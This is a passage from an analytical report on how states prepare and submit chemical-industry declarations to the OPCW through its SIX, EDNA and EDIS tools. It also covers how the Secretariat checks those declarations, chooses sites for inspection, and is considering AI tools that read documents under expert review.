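In 2016, half of the ADPAs that came through SIX arrived in the last two days before the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2016). The Secretariat saw this as a benefit, because states could spend longer preparing their declarations without worrying about delivery. However, uploading late also leaves states little time to solve a technical problem.

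The OPCW found in 2022 that users report the most problems with SIX around the declaration deadlines, and that most of these problems concern their accounts. This must be partly because more people are using the system then, and probably also because many officials log in only a few times a year. Between declarations they may have changed phones, forgotten a PIN or missed the expiry of a key.

The Secretariat planned to start checking accounts before each declaration round in 2022, so that it could fix faulty ones with their holders. It did not mention these checks in its 2025 or 2026 updates on SIX, and they may never have become routine. In 2025 the Secretariat also promised an illustrated guide with answers to common questions for the second half of that year, but the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) postpones it to the second half of 2026.

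Security measures may have caused some of the faults. At the end of 2015 the Secretariat finished an exercise in which users replaced encryption keys that were close to expiry. In February 2021 it gave every user a new login token, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2021).

The Secretariat also replaces its own key pair every two years, and users then have to download the new public key from Catalyst. An official who missed the change would encrypt the next declaration with an outdated key. If a user's key expires, the Secretariat will not send that person anything through SIX until it has the new key.

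### Who bears the risk

The current terms divide responsibility for a file roughly according to who has it:

| What needs protection | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| A user's password, login codes and private key | The user |
| The Secretariat's private key | The Secretariat |
| A declaration before the upload | The state |
| A declaration after the upload | The Secretariat |
| A document from the Secretariat, until the user first downloads it | The Secretariat |
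| The same document after the download | The state |

The state must also choose the right classification for what it sends. Users must report any suspected security incident to the Secretariat, which investigates and reports the outcome to those concerned. The Secretariat logs everything users do in SIX, may use the logs in an investigation or dispute, and can suspend accounts for suspicious activity.

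Under a clause it added in 2025, the OPCW is not liable "under any circumstances" for loss or damage that a state suffers from using SIX, and it will not accept claims. The OPCW also disclaims responsibility for faults in the software it licenses from companies.

This clause is hard to reconcile with another, under which either side, including the Secretariat, "may be held liable" if it discloses information without authorisation. Together they may mean that a state could establish that the Secretariat was at fault but could not collect money for it. The OPCW has a separate procedure for disputes about breaches of confidentiality. Other disputes that the two sides cannot settle go to a single arbitrator at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

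Suppose a competitor learned Harbour Works' production capacity from the Secretariat's copy of the declaration. The Secretariat would have failed in its duty to protect that information, but the state could not claim for the damage under the SIX terms. If the leak was instead the fault of the state's own official and Harbour Works sued the OPCW, the state would have to cover the OPCW's losses.

The OPCW describes SIX as a "courtesy" to its users and can limit it or shut it down at any time. States can still deliver declarations by hand, and would have to if SIX were unavailable. Losing SIX would most disrupt a state that had stopped sending declarations by pouch and had planned its schedule around same-day uploads.

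The Secretariat can also change the terms at any time, and anyone who continues to use SIX accepts the new version. It held online discussions with states before the 2025 changes, which took effect on 16 May. It emailed users about them on 21 May, according to a copy of the OPCW's *Notification on the amended SIX Terms and Conditions* (2025) in the Estonian Health Board's public document register. An official who uploaded a file between those dates may therefore have accepted terms they had never seen.

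### What encryption leaves exposed

SIX does not encrypt the text of its emails or anything else the official types outside the encrypted files. The OPCW tells users to keep classified information out of the emails. An official who wrote "corrected capacity for Harbour Works: 40 tonnes a year" in a message would disclose the figure even if the attachment was encrypted. Encrypting a file does not necessarily hide its name, so a careful official would also choose a file name that reveals nothing sensitive.

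Encryption also does not protect the declaration before the official encrypts it or after the Secretariat decrypts it. The figures for Harbour Works are stored unencrypted in the National Authority's database, probably on the same computer as the private key. Someone who broke into that computer could read them without having to attack SIX.

A thief who stole a state official's private key could forge the state's signature and open documents that the Secretariat had encrypted for that official. The thief could not open declarations the official had sent, because those need the Secretariat's private key. The Secretariat's key is the more valuable target, since it opens declarations from every state that uses SIX. Replacing it every two years limits how many declarations a single theft could expose.

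On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers who had parked beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi and capturing users' login details, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. Neither the ministry nor the OPCW (2018), in its statement on the operation, mentioned SIX.

The Secretariat was introducing the second login factor at around the same time, but it did not link the two. It had started the security changes in late 2017. The second factor addresses this kind of attack, since a stolen password alone no longer gives access to an account. Because the files are encrypted, an intruder who got into the portal would still need a private key to read the declarations.

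### Documents from the Secretariat to states

SIX has always worked in both directions, but the Secretariat could at first send only a narrow range of documents. It used SIX mainly for letters about a state's own declarations and, increasingly, for final inspection reports. Each state chose the highest classification it was willing to receive. If a state did not choose one, the Secretariat sent it only unclassified documents.

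Letters about transfer discrepancies were more difficult because they contain trade data from two states. The Secretariat had been testing a way for states to exchange classified information with each other, partly to resolve these discrepancies, but the prototype fell behind schedule in 2016.

The arrangement introduced in 2017 was more cautious. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2017), the Secretariat would send the letters itself, and only if both the importing and the exporting state had registered for SIX. Otherwise, both states received them on paper. If the two states had chosen different classifications, the higher one applied.

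In the earlier example, the trading company bought 1.80 tonnes of precursor from Belgium. If Belgium had declared exports of 2.50 tonnes, the Secretariat could have written to both governments through SIX. But if Belgium had not registered for SIX, the importing state would have had to wait for a paper letter, even though it used SIX for everything else.

The 2025 terms removed these restrictions. The Secretariat can now send registered users documents at every level up to OPCW Highly Protected, including those containing information from states that have not registered. That year it used SIX to send discrepancy letters to 44 states and redacted copies of other states' declarations to 35. It also sent two states its yearly report on verification.

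The new terms also cover laboratories. The OPCW accredits certain laboratories to analyse samples, and 11 of them were using SIX by April 2026. The system is still only for information related to verification, although the Secretariat has considered using it for other parts of the Convention, such as assistance to states that face a chemical attack, since at least 2016.

The change also affects states that have not registered. Until 2025, if a state did not trust SIX and stayed out of it, the Secretariat would not use SIX to send a discrepancy letter containing that state's data. Such a state can still deliver its declaration by hand, but the Secretariat may now send information from that declaration to other governments through SIX.

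## Which states use the electronic tools, and why do others stay with paper?

A National Authority decides separately whether to prepare each declaration with software and whether to send it through SIX. In 2022, 53 states prepared their ADPAs electronically, but 38 sent them through SIX. At least 15 states therefore made an electronic file and delivered it some other way, most likely on a disc or USB stick that a diplomat took to the Secretariat.

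States outside SIX do not necessarily use paper, and it is hard to find out which states are outside it. The OPCW keeps the list of SIX members on Catalyst, and its public updates give only totals and regional shares. Its counts of EDNA and EDIS users do not name countries either.

### Preparing declarations

The OPCW published these counts in its status reports on VIS. Each row shows the year in which states filed, so the 2022 row covers ADPAs for 2021.

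| Filed in | Used EDNA | Used EDIS | Used their own tools | All electronic declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 48 | – | 5 | 53 |
| 2020 | 38 | 5 | 5 | 48 |
| 2021 | 29 | 20 | 5 | 54 |
| 2022 | 24 | 24 | 5 | 53 |

The OPCW counted only EDNA users in 2018. If five states also used their own tools that year, as in every later year, then 61 states prepared their declarations electronically, more than in any year since.

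The number of states using OPCW software fell from 56 in 2018 to 48 in 2019, before EDIS was available. The OPCW did not explain the drop. The number was also 48 in 2022, after the OPCW had released EDIS, a better program.

Combined use of EDNA and EDIS was lowest in 2020, at 43 users. The pandemic may have contributed, since the deadline fell at the end of March, when many governments had just sent their staff home. An official whose copy of EDNA was on one office computer could not have used it from home.

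Most states that adopted EDIS were already filing electronically. Between 2020 and 2022, EDIS gained 19 users while EDNA lost 14. The five states with their own tools were probably the same five throughout, but the OPCW does not name them.

There is no later count of the states using EDIS or EDNA. The OPCW (2025) reported on EDIS training and SIX registrations in its annual report for 2024 but did not give this number, and its 2025 and 2026 updates on SIX do not give it either. It is therefore unclear whether the states that still used EDNA in 2022 have since moved to EDIS or gone back to paper.

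### Sending declarations

SIX has gained members every year, but the number of ADPAs that arrive through it has not kept pace.

| Year | States registered for SIX | ADPAs sent through SIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46 (January 2018) | 33 |
| 2018 | 56 | 46 |
| 2019 | 59 | 46 |
| 2020 | 60 | – |
| 2021 | 61 | 38 |
| 2022 | 62 | 38 |
| 2024 | 66 | 41 |
| 2025 | 67 (April) | 40 (by April) |
| 2026 | 69 (April) | 42 (by April) |

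Most of the growth in SIX registrations came early. The system gained 12 states between July 2017 and July 2018 and 13 in the nearly eight years after that.

The number of ADPAs sent through SIX rose from 28 in 2016 to 46 in 2018, stayed at 46 in 2019 and had fallen to 38 by 2021. The OPCW's update for 2019 gives 46 for both 2018 and 2019 but still describes "a significant increase year over year", a phrase that also appears in the update for 2018. Its update for 2021 does not mention the fall.

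In 2018, 10 more states had registered for SIX than used it for their ADPAs. By 2024 the gap had grown to 25. Some of these 25 may not have filed an ADPA, and others may have registered mainly to receive letters from the Secretariat. But some had presumably set up SIX and then stopped using it for declarations.

The OPCW's own percentages are more encouraging. It reported that 52% of the ADPAs it had received by 30 April 2025 (40 of 77) came through SIX. The following year, the share was 58% (42 of 72) by 21 April.

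Both totals look too low. According to the OPCW's list of submission dates, 76 states had filed ADPAs for 2024 by the deadline of 31 March 2025, and 12 more filed during April. That makes 88, not 77, and would reduce the share from 52% to 45%. The 2026 figure of 72 equals the number of states that had met the deadline, so it is right for 21 April only if no state filed in the three weeks after the deadline. In the same three weeks of the previous year, 11 states filed.

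Full-year counts avoid this problem. States submitted 38 of 95 ADPAs through SIX in 2022. In 2024 they submitted 41 of 102 that way, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), so the share was about 40% in both years.

### How large a share is that?

The answer depends on which states one thinks ought to be using the system. At the end of 2024 the figures were:

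| Out of | Registered for SIX (66 states) | Sent their ADPA through SIX (41 states) |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 States Parties | 34% | 21% |
| The 102 that filed an ADPA | 65% | 40% |
| The 88 that had something to declare | 75% | 47% |
| The 80 with declarable facilities | 83% | 51% |

SIX looks less successful than it is when measured against all 193 members, because about 90 of them filed nothing. The Convention does not oblige a state with nothing to declare to report that, and states that file nil declarations do so voluntarily, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2023).

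The figure of 80 covers only states with plants, but a state without plants may also register for SIX, for example to declare its imports. Some of the 66 registered states could therefore fall outside the 80, and the share of states with plants that have registered may be lower than 83%.

The 102 states that filed declarations are the best baseline for measuring use of a tool that exists to deliver them, though that number may be slightly too small. According to the ADPAs for 2023, 124 states traded in Schedule 3 chemicals, so at least 22 appeared in other countries' declarations without filing their own. Some will have traded too little to need to file, but others may have owed a declaration.

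In 2022, 27% of all members prepared their declarations electronically, or 56% of the 95 that filed. At least 42 states filed without an electronic file that the Secretariat could load into its database. At most 13 of them filed nil declarations, so Secretariat staff would have had to enter or convert data from at least 29.

### Users by region

The OPCW publishes the regional shares of SIX users as percentages. In most years these correspond to whole numbers of states, which makes it possible to work out how many each region had:

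| Regional group | July 2017 | July 2021 | April 2026 | Share in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Other States | 16 | 18 | 18 | 26% |
| Asia | 11 | 15 | 18 | 26% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 14 | 16 | 23% |
| Eastern Europe | 8 | 10 | 11 | 16% |
| Africa | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9% |
| Total | 44 | 61 | 69 | 100% |

The Western group, which also includes countries such as the United States and Australia, accounted for only 2 of the 25 states that SIX gained over this period. Most of the Western states that wanted SIX had joined by 2017.

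The percentages for April 2025 do not fit this series. The Western group's 32% and Africa's 4% match their shares of the 124 individual account holders at the time (40 and 5 people), not of the 67 states. Africa's share appears to more than double between the 2025 and 2026 updates, probably only because the OPCW switched from counting people to counting states.

Africa still has the fewest users, but it also has the fewest declarations to send. Only 13 African states filed an ADPA for 2024, and three of those filed nil declarations.

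### How much registered states use SIX

The Secretariat received 250 documents through SIX between the end of April 2025 and 21 April 2026, an average of fewer than four per registered state. The total was about the same as in 2018 and 2019, when fewer states were registered. Most of the documents are declarations and corrections to declarations. About 14% of everything that states have sent through SIX since 2014 was unclassified.

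Traffic from the Secretariat to states has widened more. In 2025, 44 states received discrepancy letters through SIX. That was about half of the states concerned, if their number was similar to the 89 states with discrepancies in the ADPAs for 2023. Fewer states received redacted declarations (35) or the yearly verification report (2) this way, but the OPCW plans to distribute the next verification report through SIX.

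### Britain and Mauritius

The United Kingdom collects data for the OPCW from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 they submitted the following declarations on the previous year's activities:

| Type of declaration | UK organisations in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 |
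| Schedule 2 | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 |
| OCPFs | 66 |
| Smaller quantities and trade, for the national totals | 253 |

The organisations in the last row account for three-quarters of the paperwork, although the British declaration lists none of them as a site. Britain sets no minimum quantity for this data, so a firm must report even a small import of a Schedule 3 chemical.

The number of British organisations declaring OCPFs has fallen by more than half, from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. But the number reporting only for the national totals has fallen by only about a tenth since the government first collected this data, from 281 in 2004 to 253, so the work of collecting the figures has shrunk much less than the declared industry.

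Britain runs its own online system, which the CWC UK National Authority describes in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies. The system emails a company's main contact and a senior person, such as the company secretary, when a declaration is due. The online form already contains the previous year's details of the site and its plants. The company fills in its chemicals and the firms it bought them from or sold them to, starting from the previous year's list, which can run to 100 firms or more.

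The system checks that the form is complete and the quantities add up, and it does not accept the form until the company has fixed any errors. Officials cannot see drafts, but they review every submitted form and can send it back. If the person responsible is away, a registered colleague can take over. After the review, the National Authority sends the national declaration to The Hague through SIX.

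Mauritius, by contrast, declares only its national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals. It filed its ADPA for 2024 on 11 February 2025, five weeks before Britain.

The OPCW's lists do not show how a declaration arrived, so Mauritius may use EDIS and SIX or neither. But it would gain little from them. EDIS saves an official from retyping site entries and adding up columns, and Mauritius has no sites and very few numbers. To use SIX, it would have to maintain encryption keys, passwords and login tokens for a document it sends once a year. If the figures are unclassified, an official could email them.

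Mauritius is not unusual. Of the 101 states that filed declarations for 2024, 12 declared only Schedule 3 totals and 11 filed nil declarations.

### Why some states stay out

Using SIX is optional under the 2025 terms, and a state can leave at any time. The OPCW has not published a survey of states that do not use its tools, so there is little direct evidence about their reasons.

The best-supported explanation is that many states have little to declare. This fits the 23 states above, many of the African states, and the OPCW's statement that there was too little demand for new EDIS features in 2024. But it cannot explain every case, because at least 47 of the 88 states with something to declare for 2023 did not use SIX, and only about a dozen states a year declare nothing but Schedule 3 totals.

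Some governments may have security rules that prevent them from sending classified documents over the internet, even when encrypted. Such rules are plausible in states with Schedule 1 facilities or a strict policy on encryption products. However, Britain, whose Schedule 1 facility is at its defence laboratory at Porton Down, sends all its declarations through SIX. In 2018 the OPCW reported that several states wanted to stop using paper altogether for confidential information. No OPCW document on SIX names a state that stayed out of SIX because of its security rules.

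Staff turnover probably matters more for states that have registered and then stopped using SIX. In April 2025 the 67 registered states had 124 users, with a limit of two per state, so about ten states must have had only one. If that person changed jobs, nobody in the country could log in until the state had registered a successor. The growing gap between registrations and use and the OPCW's report that most technical problems with SIX concern accounts both fit this explanation. But the OPCW does not publish how many accounts lapse, so the explanation remains an inference.

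The limit rose to four in May 2025, and within a year the number of users had grown by 13 and the number of states by 2. Some governments evidently wanted more people to have access. If turnover was a major cause of the gap, the gap should narrow over the next few declaration rounds.

Some states do not use EDIS because they have their own software, but this does not explain why other states use paper. The five states with their own tools already submit electronic files and count towards the totals.

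Some states also have difficulty with an earlier step, identifying declarable activities and collecting the data, and the Secretariat helps them individually. If a National Authority does not know which companies import a chemical, EDIS cannot supply that information. Such a state may file on paper, or not at all, for reasons unrelated to the tools.

Habit may explain why 24 states still used EDNA in 2022, two years after EDIS replaced it. Their lists of sites were already in EDNA, the program still worked, and their staff knew how to use it.

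### What training achieved

In 2018 the OPCW trained people from 54 states to use EDNA, and 56 states used it that year. Only 48 states used it in 2019. Some of the people trained must have come from states that already used the program, perhaps to replace colleagues who had left. If so, the training helped states keep using EDNA but did little to bring in new ones.

The Secretariat also visited six National Authorities in 2018 to help them set up SIX. That year registrations rose from 46 to 56, the largest increase in the years for which the OPCW gives comparable figures. The OPCW said the visits, and meetings it held with individual states at two conferences, sped up adoption.

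The timing supports only part of this claim. All ten new states had registered by the end of July, so the meetings at the two November conferences (the annual meeting of National Authorities and the yearly conference of member states) cannot have caused the increase. The visits could have, but the OPCW does not give their dates or name the countries. Even if all six visited states registered as a result, four others joined without a visit.

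The Secretariat also simplified the SIX login between late 2017 and mid-2018, and the yearly declaration deadline fell in the same period. The OPCW has observed that registrations rise most when states are preparing their declarations, so some of the ten would probably have joined anyway.

In 2020 and 2021 the pandemic forced the Secretariat to hold its SIX meetings online, and registrations rose by only one a year. Online meetings may be less effective than visits, or the states most interested in SIX may already have joined by 2018, leaving those with the least to gain.

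Online teaching worked better for EDIS. The Secretariat taught it by video conference in 2020 and 2021, and the number of states using it rose from 5 to 20. The number reached 24 in 2022, when classroom courses resumed. Most of these states were probably switching from EDNA and already knew how to prepare an electronic declaration. Switching tools is easier to teach on a video call than moving from paper.

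## What does the Secretariat do with a declaration after it arrives?

Every declaration, electronic or not, goes to the Declarations Branch in the Secretariat's Verification Division. Staff have to get the figures into VIS, the Secretariat's set of databases and applications, before they can check them properly or use them to plan inspections. The OPCW's reports on VIS mostly describe software projects, so parts of the daily routine have to be inferred.

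### From the inbox to the database

In the earlier example, the Secretariat decrypted the declaration for Harbour Works and Mill Road on the morning of Tuesday 31 March 2026. Staff then have to register it by recording what arrived, from which state and when. VIS had an older module for tracking documents, but in September 2022 the OPCW was preparing to capture declarations in a newer document management system and move the old records there. It is unclear which of the two systems staff use to register declarations today.

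The declaration also has to move to another network. States upload files to SIX over the internet, but the OPCW keeps sensitive information from states on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the outside. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of 15 experts who advised the OPCW on AI, describes this network. It is presumably the one the OPCW called the Secure Critical Network in 2019, on which it manages verification documents.

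Someone must therefore carry each file to the secure network, perhaps on a USB stick. The OPCW's public reports on SIX and VIS don't describe this step or explain whether staff decrypt the file before or after it. Decrypting it afterwards would be safer, because the readable version would exist only on the secure network, whereas an intruder could read a declaration decrypted on a computer with an internet connection.

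Next, staff enter the data into VIS. They can load XML files directly, but nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that file declarations send something else, according to the OPCW's working group. The figures for 2022 implied about the same proportion. Some of these states send printed or handwritten pages and others send other electronic files, and staff have to enter all of this data by hand.

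A third of the states may account for much less than a third of the data. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and the working group did not say which ones arrive in non-standard formats. States with the longest declarations have the strongest reason to use software, so the declarations that staff type in may be mostly short. Any long ones would take considerable work. At five minutes a page, a 2,000-page declaration would take one person about four weeks.

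States can file in any of the OPCW's six official languages, which adds to the Secretariat's work. In an XML file, the amount that Harbour Works consumed is in the same field whatever the language, but on paper someone has to understand the language to find it. Chemical names are particularly difficult because the same compound can have different names in different languages and naming systems. Officials who use EDIS avoid most of this problem by choosing the chemical from a list.

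### Checks and questions

VIS checks the data against much the same rules as EDNA. Staff must type in a paper declaration before VIS can check it, so a warning could reflect a mistake by the state or by the typist.

Suppose the state had declared on paper and a typist entered Mill Road's consumption as 5.09 tonnes instead of 5.90. The two plants would then add up to 7.49 tonnes, while the national total on the paper form is 8.30. VIS could flag the mismatch, and someone would have to check the form to find out whether the state or the typist had made the mistake. If the typist had instead entered the wrong building number for the plant, comparing totals would not reveal the mistake.

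The Secretariat can also compare one state's figures with another's, which no National Authority can do alone. It uses this to find transfer discrepancies.

When a problem is in the declaration itself, the Secretariat writes to the state through SIX or the state's permanent representation. The state can explain the figure or send an amendment, which staff also have to process. If the amendment is on paper, they have to type in data again.

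Preparing a declaration electronically and sending it electronically therefore save different kinds of work:

| What the state does | Delivery | Getting the data into VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an XML file through SIX | Same day | Staff load the file |
| Has a diplomat deliver an XML file on a disc or USB stick | Depends on the pouch and the diplomat | Staff load the file |
| Sends a scanned form through SIX | Same day | Staff type in the data |
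| Has a diplomat deliver paper forms | Depends on the pouch and the diplomat | Staff type in the data |

Sending a scan through SIX helps the state meet its deadline, but the Secretariat still has to type in the figures. An XML file on a USB stick arrives later but needs no typing. The OPCW usually measures progress by the share of ADPAs that come through SIX, which counts scans and XML files alike.

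Delays have consequences beyond the Declarations Branch. The OPCW warns that late declarations can affect both their evaluation and the planning of inspections.

### Choosing sites for inspection

Harbour Works and Mill Road are both below the 10-tonne threshold for routine inspection. If Mill Road produced 12 tonnes next year, it would become open to inspection, and the Secretariat would normally learn this from the declaration. If an official entered 12 kilograms by mistake, the plant would stay off the list of sites open to inspection.

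The Secretariat cannot visit every inspectable site each year, so it has to choose. Under the treaty, it decides how often to inspect Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities according to the risk they pose, which depends on the chemical, the plant and what the plant does. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs it makes a random draw with weights. The table shows how this works out, using the numbers of facilities and inspections in the OPCW's annual report for 2024:

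| Category | How the Secretariat chooses | Average time between inspections at the 2024 rate | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | By risk | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | By risk | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Weighted random draw | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | Weighted random draw | 32 years | 8 |

These are averages, and the Secretariat will inspect a plant more often if it considers the plant risky. A typical OCPF can expect one inspection in a generation, and in the meantime the Secretariat depends on the plant's yearly declaration entry.

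In a weighted draw, some sites are more likely to be selected for inspection than others. The treaty names the main factors that affect a site's chances. The Secretariat must distribute inspections fairly across the world and consider what it knows about each site's characteristics and activities.

Suppose a state has ten OCPFs. Eight make ordinary solvents and get one ticket each. The other two make compounds containing phosphorus, which nerve agents also contain, and get three tickets each. If the Secretariat draws one of the 14 tickets, each phosphorus site has a 21% chance of being chosen and each solvent site has a 7% chance. If the state wrongly declares one of the phosphorus sites as a solvent site, that site has one ticket out of 12, and its chance falls to 8%. The numbers are illustrative, but any weighting by activity has this weakness, because the Secretariat cannot give a site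 more weight for an activity the state did not declare unless it knows about it from another source.

The OCPF entry also contains few facts that can be used as weights. It gives the site's location, main activities, number of plants and a production range. In 2024, States and the Secretariat were still discussing how well the selection of OCPFs worked and the method for assessing risk at Schedule 2 sites.

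The list that the Secretariat draws from is fairly current. In 2024, states updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable OCPFs, leaving about 23 sites without an update. But an up-to-date entry can still be wrong. Errors in declarations led to three OCPF inspections that year at sites that were not open to inspection.

### Sites with a history

The Secretariat also takes past inspections into account in the draw. Some sites contain plants in more than one category. If Mill Road also made 300 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and 500 tonnes of an unscheduled solvent, it would be in the draws for both Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

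Since 2014, once inspectors have visited such a site under one category, the Secretariat has treated it as previously inspected in the random draws for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The site should therefore be selected less often, which spares the company repeated visits and leaves more inspections for sites that inspectors have not yet visited.

The approach depends on VIS linking each site to its history, which is difficult when companies reorganise. If Mill Road's owner sold the solvent plant, the state might declare two sites the next year instead of one. A database that treated the solvent plant as new would show no past inspections there, which could make the plant more likely to be drawn for inspection than it should be. The same problem arises when two neighbouring sites merge.

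When a site split or merged with another, staff used to update the records by hand. In 2018 the Secretariat added a "split and merge" function to its Verification Information System (VIS), according to the OPCW's status report from January 2019. A verification officer records the change as the state declared it, and VIS links the earlier inspections to the new site or sites. The OPCW said this eliminated the risk of errors. The function should prevent mistakes in copying the inspection history, but an officer still has to notice from the declaration that a site has split.

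### How many inspections the OPCW can afford

The Secretariat carried out 241 industry inspections in each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021 because of the pandemic, and had recovered to 200 by 2024. Member states approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025).

Most of the change in the number of inspections falls on the sites that the Secretariat picks at random. It carried out 160 industry inspections in 2022 (OPCW, 2023) and 200 in 2024. It inspected 11 Schedule 1 facilities in each year, and more Schedule 2 sites in 2022 (49, compared with 42). But in 2022 it inspected only 94 OCPFs, compared with 137 in 2024, and 6 Schedule 3 sites, compared with 10. An OCPF's chance of inspection therefore depends on the OPCW's budget as well as on its own declaration.

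The Secretariat also saves money by combining visits. In 2024 it organised 54 "sequential" missions, in which a team inspects one site after another on the same trip. Forty-two of these missions stayed within one country.

Once the Secretariat has chosen a site, the inspection team needs a mandate, which is the Director-General's instructions for that inspection. Much of the content, such as the site's address and declared activities, is already in VIS. In 2022 the Secretariat began using an add-on to its data-analysis software to produce these mandates more efficiently. Inspectors write their reports in a separate program, the Electronic Inspections Tool, which the Secretariat upgraded in 2024.

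### What other governments receive

The Secretariat also uses declarations to inform member states about one another, but the public learns only totals. According to the annual report for 2024, 59 states traded about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals in 2023, and 124 states traded about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The report also shows that seven states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the Convention, without naming any of them. The OPCW's confidentiality rules prevent it from publishing details such as how much of a particular chemical one state produced.

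Governments can see more than this. Each year the Secretariat sends them a classified account of its work, the Verification Implementation Report.

Twice a year, the Secretariat also distributes redacted copies of states' declarations. Recipients can look for things the Secretariat might miss. For example, a government that knows its neighbour's chemical industry well might notice that the neighbour's declaration omits a large plant.

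The OPCW's updates on SIX do not explain what the Secretariat removes or how. It may follow the classifications that states choose. Other governments might then see the address of Harbour Works but not its production capacity, which the state marked as OPCW Highly Protected. A program could delete every field with a given classification from an XML file, whereas a person would have to find the figures in a scanned form and black them out. Electronic files could therefore save work at this stage too, although the OPCW has not said whether they do.

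### The parts of VIS

VIS, whose concept dates from 2005, also includes EDIS and SIX. The Secretariat itself relies on four main parts to handle declarations:

| Part | What the Secretariat uses it for | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Industry module (VIS-Industry) | Collecting and storing data from Article VI declarations | Replacement about 40% complete at the end of 2024 |
| Document management system | Registering and storing the documents themselves | First phase complete in late 2018; work to include declarations still under way in 2022 |
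| Data warehouse | Bringing together data from different systems for analysis | Connected to the first dashboards in 2019 |
| Dashboards and reports | Showing the data in charts and tables | About 60% of the development complete when the Secretariat paused the project in 2024 |

The industry module holds the figure of 2.40 tonnes for Harbour Works, and the Secretariat would keep the declaration containing that figure in the document management system. The two systems need to be connected so that staff can trace a figure back to the page it came from. The OPCW was still working on this connection in 2022.

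A data warehouse is a separate database for analysis. It combines data from the systems that staff use every day so that they can answer questions that need data from more than one. For example, an analyst could use declaration and inspection data to find which OCPFs in a region have changed their declared activities since their last inspection.

The dashboards are interactive charts of the data in the warehouse. The Secretariat started in 2019 with dashboards on chemical weapons declarations, according to the OPCW's status report from January 2020. By the end of that year it had 18 dashboards, some of them on industry declarations and the selection of sites, the OPCW reported in February 2021. It built them in Qlik Sense, a commercial program that was to replace an older one, Cognos. The Secretariat paused the project in 2024 and planned to resume it in 2025.

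### Replacing the industry module

Every Article VI declaration depends on the industry module, which is ageing. In 2022 the OPCW told its member states that the module would, "with time, become increasingly unstable". The Secretariat had been preparing to replace it since 2019, when it limited work on the module to bug fixes and small improvements so that it would have a stable version to rely on during the replacement.

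The project began in 2020. The Secretariat analysed the old module, documented everything it did, designed a new structure and planned the programming, which it expected to begin in the second quarter of 2021. It needed the documentation because it had to reproduce the old module's functions, including small additions made over the years, such as the one for split and merged sites.

Unexpected staff changes in the project team prevented the programming from starting on time, according to the OPCW's September 2022 report. The Secretariat finished the design, listed all the tasks and paused the project. It planned to recruit replacements by the end of 2022 and then review the schedule. The OPCW did not say how many people had left, but the loss must have been large relative to the size of the team.

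Work had resumed by 2024, when the Secretariat developed the core modules for the three schedules and for OCPFs. At the end of that year it estimated that the project was 40% complete. It planned to continue programming throughout 2025 and deliver the new module at the end of 2026.

This schedule looks optimistic. If the work restarted at the beginning of 2023, the project advanced by at most 40 percentage points in two years and would need to advance by 60 in the next two. It could speed up now that the core modules exist, but the Secretariat would also have to transfer data going back to 1997 and test the new module against the old one, and problems often appear only at that stage.

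It is not yet clear whether the Secretariat will meet the deadline. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists 25 OPCW documents from 14 September to 2 November 2026, none of them a status report on VIS. The catalogue is incomplete and can lag behind publication, so a report may exist. Until the new module is ready, the Secretariat presumably has to keep using the old one.

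### Who checks the Secretariat's work?

The OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight audits the organisation, but its assignments in 2015, 2018 and 2022 did not include the handling of declarations. The OPCW reports that the office completed six audits and evaluations in 2015, on subjects such as budgeting and risk management, five in 2018, including one on sick leave (OPCW, 2019), and six in 2022, including one on credit cards (OPCW, 2024).

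The closest was a 2015 audit of IT business continuity (keeping computer systems running after a failure), which may have covered VIS. The office also does separate quality audits, including four in 2018. The lists cover only three years, so the office may well have examined declarations at another time, but they suggest that it has not done so regularly.

The AI working group's report is the most direct public criticism of how the Secretariat handles declarations. The group included members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and heard presentations from the Secretariat's verification and inspection staff, so it probably learned about the typing from people close to the work. But its task was to look for uses of AI, not to conduct an audit, so it may have emphasised problems that AI could solve.

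### Could software read the paper declarations?

The working group concluded that the Secretariat lacks the structured, machine-readable data it needs to find inconsistencies, anomalies and trends. But VIS already stores figures from declarations, and the Secretariat uses them to find hundreds of transfer discrepancies a year. The group was probably referring to everything that is not in VIS in a usable form. It mentioned unscanned paper archives, poor-quality scans, and files without enough information about their contents.

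It recommended an AI system that would process a declaration in three stages:

1. The system converts the document into machine-readable text and translates it into English if necessary. People with a professional command of both languages check the translation.
2. It extracts the relevant data and puts it into a standard structure. An expert compares the result with the original, corrects it and approves it.
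3. It stores the approved data in a secure database that staff can search by meaning as well as by exact words.

The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material and has started developing AI tools to read states' reports. The IAEA keeps these tools on a network with no internet connection and leaves decisions to people. It also preserves each document as the state submitted it, including any mistakes. If Harbour Works' consumption appeared on a form as "2.40 kg", the software would have to record 2.40 kilograms, even if every earlier declaration had been in tonnes. The Secretariat could then ask the state about the change of unit.

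The system could reduce typing, but an expert would still have to approve every record, so the time saved would depend on how often the software made mistakes. The IAEA's tools give a confidence score, which can help reviewers find doubtful passages. The working group also suggested testing the system on documents with known contents and setting an error rate that would trigger a wider review.

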